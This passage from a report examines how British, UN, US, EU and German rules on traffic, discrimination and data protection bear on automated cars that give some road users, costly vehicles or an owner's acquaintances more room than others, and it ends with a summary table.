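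The department found no agreed definition of careful and competent driving, so it describes the standard through behaviour such as anticipating hazards, obeying the rules and interacting well with other people. It rejected a numerical target for now because too few automated cars are on British roads to provide the evidence for one. The Dutch approval authority is considering a more concrete benchmark for lane-keeping systems, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

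Four of the ten draft principles bear on differential care:

- **Principle 1** requires cars to follow the Highway Code, which tells drivers to leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 miles per hour and to pass horses at under 10. The Code also gives the greatest responsibility to the people whose vehicles can do the greatest harm.
- **Principle 6** asks cars to improve safety for all, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".
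- **Principle 7** asks for consideration around pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people.
- **Principle 10** asks that any data from human drivers represent people who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

Principle 6 is the closest thing in these documents to a general rule against risk shifting. It developed from a proposed principle on equality and fairness between groups such as cyclists and pedestrians. In the two-car example, moving away from the boss's car more than doubled the risk to whoever was on the other side. If that was a cyclist, and cars did this regularly, an inspector could object that cyclists' risk had risen disproportionately, although the draft doesn't define "disproportionate". The principle would probably not apply if the person was a stranger in a car, because strangers aren't a group of road users in this sense.

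Principle 10 could remove some bad habits from a learning program's data. British drivers who wrongly fail to give way would no longer count as good examples, so the program would be less likely to copy a bias like the one in Las Vegas. But the data would still include drivers who obey every rule and leave more room beside a Mercedes. The department left explainability out of the principles because it thinks other parts of the framework can deal with it better, so the draft would not require a manufacturer to say why its car treated two similar vehicles differently.

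### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that sets international vehicle standards adopted rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the relevant agreement on 30 July, and the text, draft Regulation No. 185, counts as adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of them object, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027. According to the European Commission (2025), the EU's approval system uses such regulations either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation.

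Manufacturers will have to show that their driving system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News (2026) reports that they will also need an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life, credible tests, and continuous monitoring once the cars are on the road. As a general principle, the driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

Two proposals for official guidance show how much room this leaves for interpretation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal that manufacturers explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver. They could model a reference driver, list the behaviour they expect, or combine the two, with no approach ranked above another. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), from the engineering association SAE, proposes treating a performance shortcoming as an unreasonable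 risk only after analysing how often it occurs and how severe it is.

This test measures frequency and severity, neither of which depends on who owns a car. An automated car that slowed down for the boss would easily pass. One that moved slightly towards a stranger's parked car might also pass, because a few extra scrapes at walking pace are neither frequent nor severe. Favouritism would fail the test only once it had become dangerous.

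The United States belongs to a parallel UN agreement, and a similar global regulation takes effect there only through the country's own rule-making, as the law firm Sidley (2026) explains. But American traffic law already requires drivers to take more care around some vehicles. Under "move over" laws in all 50 states, drivers approaching an emergency vehicle stopped at the roadside with its lights flashing must change lanes if they safely can, and in most cases must slow down if they can't. The laws protect people working beside fast traffic, and a driver may not endanger someone in the next lane to comply. A car could treat the boss's car the same way without shifting risk, but a boss sitting in a queue doesn't face the danger that justifies these laws.

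### Discrimination law

Traffic rules contain little about wealth or personal ties. If an automated car gives people less room because they are poor or don't know its owner, they might turn to discrimination law. Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics, including race, sex, age and disability, but it doesn't cover being poor or being a stranger to the car's owner.

A preference for expensive cars could still amount to indirect discrimination. This happens when a rule that applies to everyone puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and whoever applies the rule can't show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Suppose a robotaxi company's cars leave extra room for vehicles worth over £60,000, which 10% of drivers in one ethnic group own, compared with 5% in another. The second group would get the extra room half as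 often. The company might defend this as a way to reduce repair bills, but it would have to explain why it couldn't achieve the same reduction by slowing down beside every car.

The claim would face an earlier obstacle, because the Act mainly covers dealings such as employment, housing, education and the supply of services, and a driver in the next lane hasn't asked the robotaxi company for a service. A company that gave disabled passengers a rougher ride would be much easier to challenge, because passengers have asked for its service. Government departments also have to consider equality when they make policy, including when they decide which automated cars to approve.

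The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on a longer list of grounds, including property. The Charter binds EU institutions, and national authorities when they apply EU law, so it could matter if an authority approved a car model that openly protected the rich. But it would give a stranger little help against a car's private owner.

### Data protection law

A car needs very little information to recognise a cyclist, but it needs more to recognise its owner's boss. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain has kept in similar form, is relevant to the second case because it covers any information about an identifiable person. That normally includes a number plate that the owner has linked to the boss.

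The regulation exempts purely personal and household activities, but the EU's Court of Justice read this exemption narrowly in 2014. It ruled that the exemption did not cover a man's home security camera that also filmed the street. A car that scans public roads for a particular plate seems at least as hard to exempt, even if its owner stores only that one plate.

Without the exemption, the owner or the manufacturer needs a legal basis for using the data. The boss could consent, but to find the boss's plate, the car has to read strangers' plates too, even if it deletes them a moment later, and it can't ask all those strangers for consent. The owner or manufacturer could instead show a legitimate interest that the other people's rights don't outweigh. Preventing collisions is a strong interest, but a car can do that without knowing who owns the vehicle beside it, and wanting to please one's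 boss is a much weaker interest.

A planner that recognises a car's model and looks up the price of its bumper is using information about the car. Inferring that the car's identifiable owner is rich is profiling under the GDPR, which includes using personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation. The GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to some fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The effect of leaving an extra half-metre of room would probably not be significant enough, but that of steering a crash towards somebody would be.

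A developer who wants an automated car to consider the repair costs of other vehicles could avoid most of these problems by having it record only a vehicle's model, without linking it to a plate or a person, and delete the record once the vehicle has passed. The same approach works for vulnerable people, since the car can recognise a wheelchair without identifying the person in it.

Germany's recording rules would be of limited help to an outsider trying to find out whether a driverless car favours some people. The Road Traffic Act requires the car's keeper to store data including its position, speed and sideways acceleration when there is an accident, a near miss or an unplanned swerve. Someone with a legal claim after a crash can ask for the data they need. But the required data don't include the distance to other road users or the reasons for a manoeuvre, and no record is required when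 the car gives a favoured person extra room and passes without incident.

The table combines the binding rules with the official guidelines and drafts, which don't have the force of law.

| | Allowed or required | Forbidden | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extra room for cyclists** | German traffic law requires a minimum distance. The Highway Code, the EU experts and the British draft support extra care. | No general ban. The EU experts oppose raising the total harm to other road users above its current level. | How much room beyond the minimum a car should leave, and how much risk drivers should accept in return |
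| **Extra room for costly cars** | Slowing down beside them, as long as the car drives safely around everyone else | In Germany, putting a car before a human life in an unavoidable accident | Whether repair costs may decide which of two empty cars gets more room |
| **Extra room for the owner's acquaintances** | Slowing down beside them, on the same condition | In Germany and the EU, weighing lives by personal characteristics when danger is unavoidable. Data protection law also forbids identifying people without a legal basis. | Whether a relationship counts as a personal characteristic, and whether a car may favour one of two similar cars in everyday traffic |
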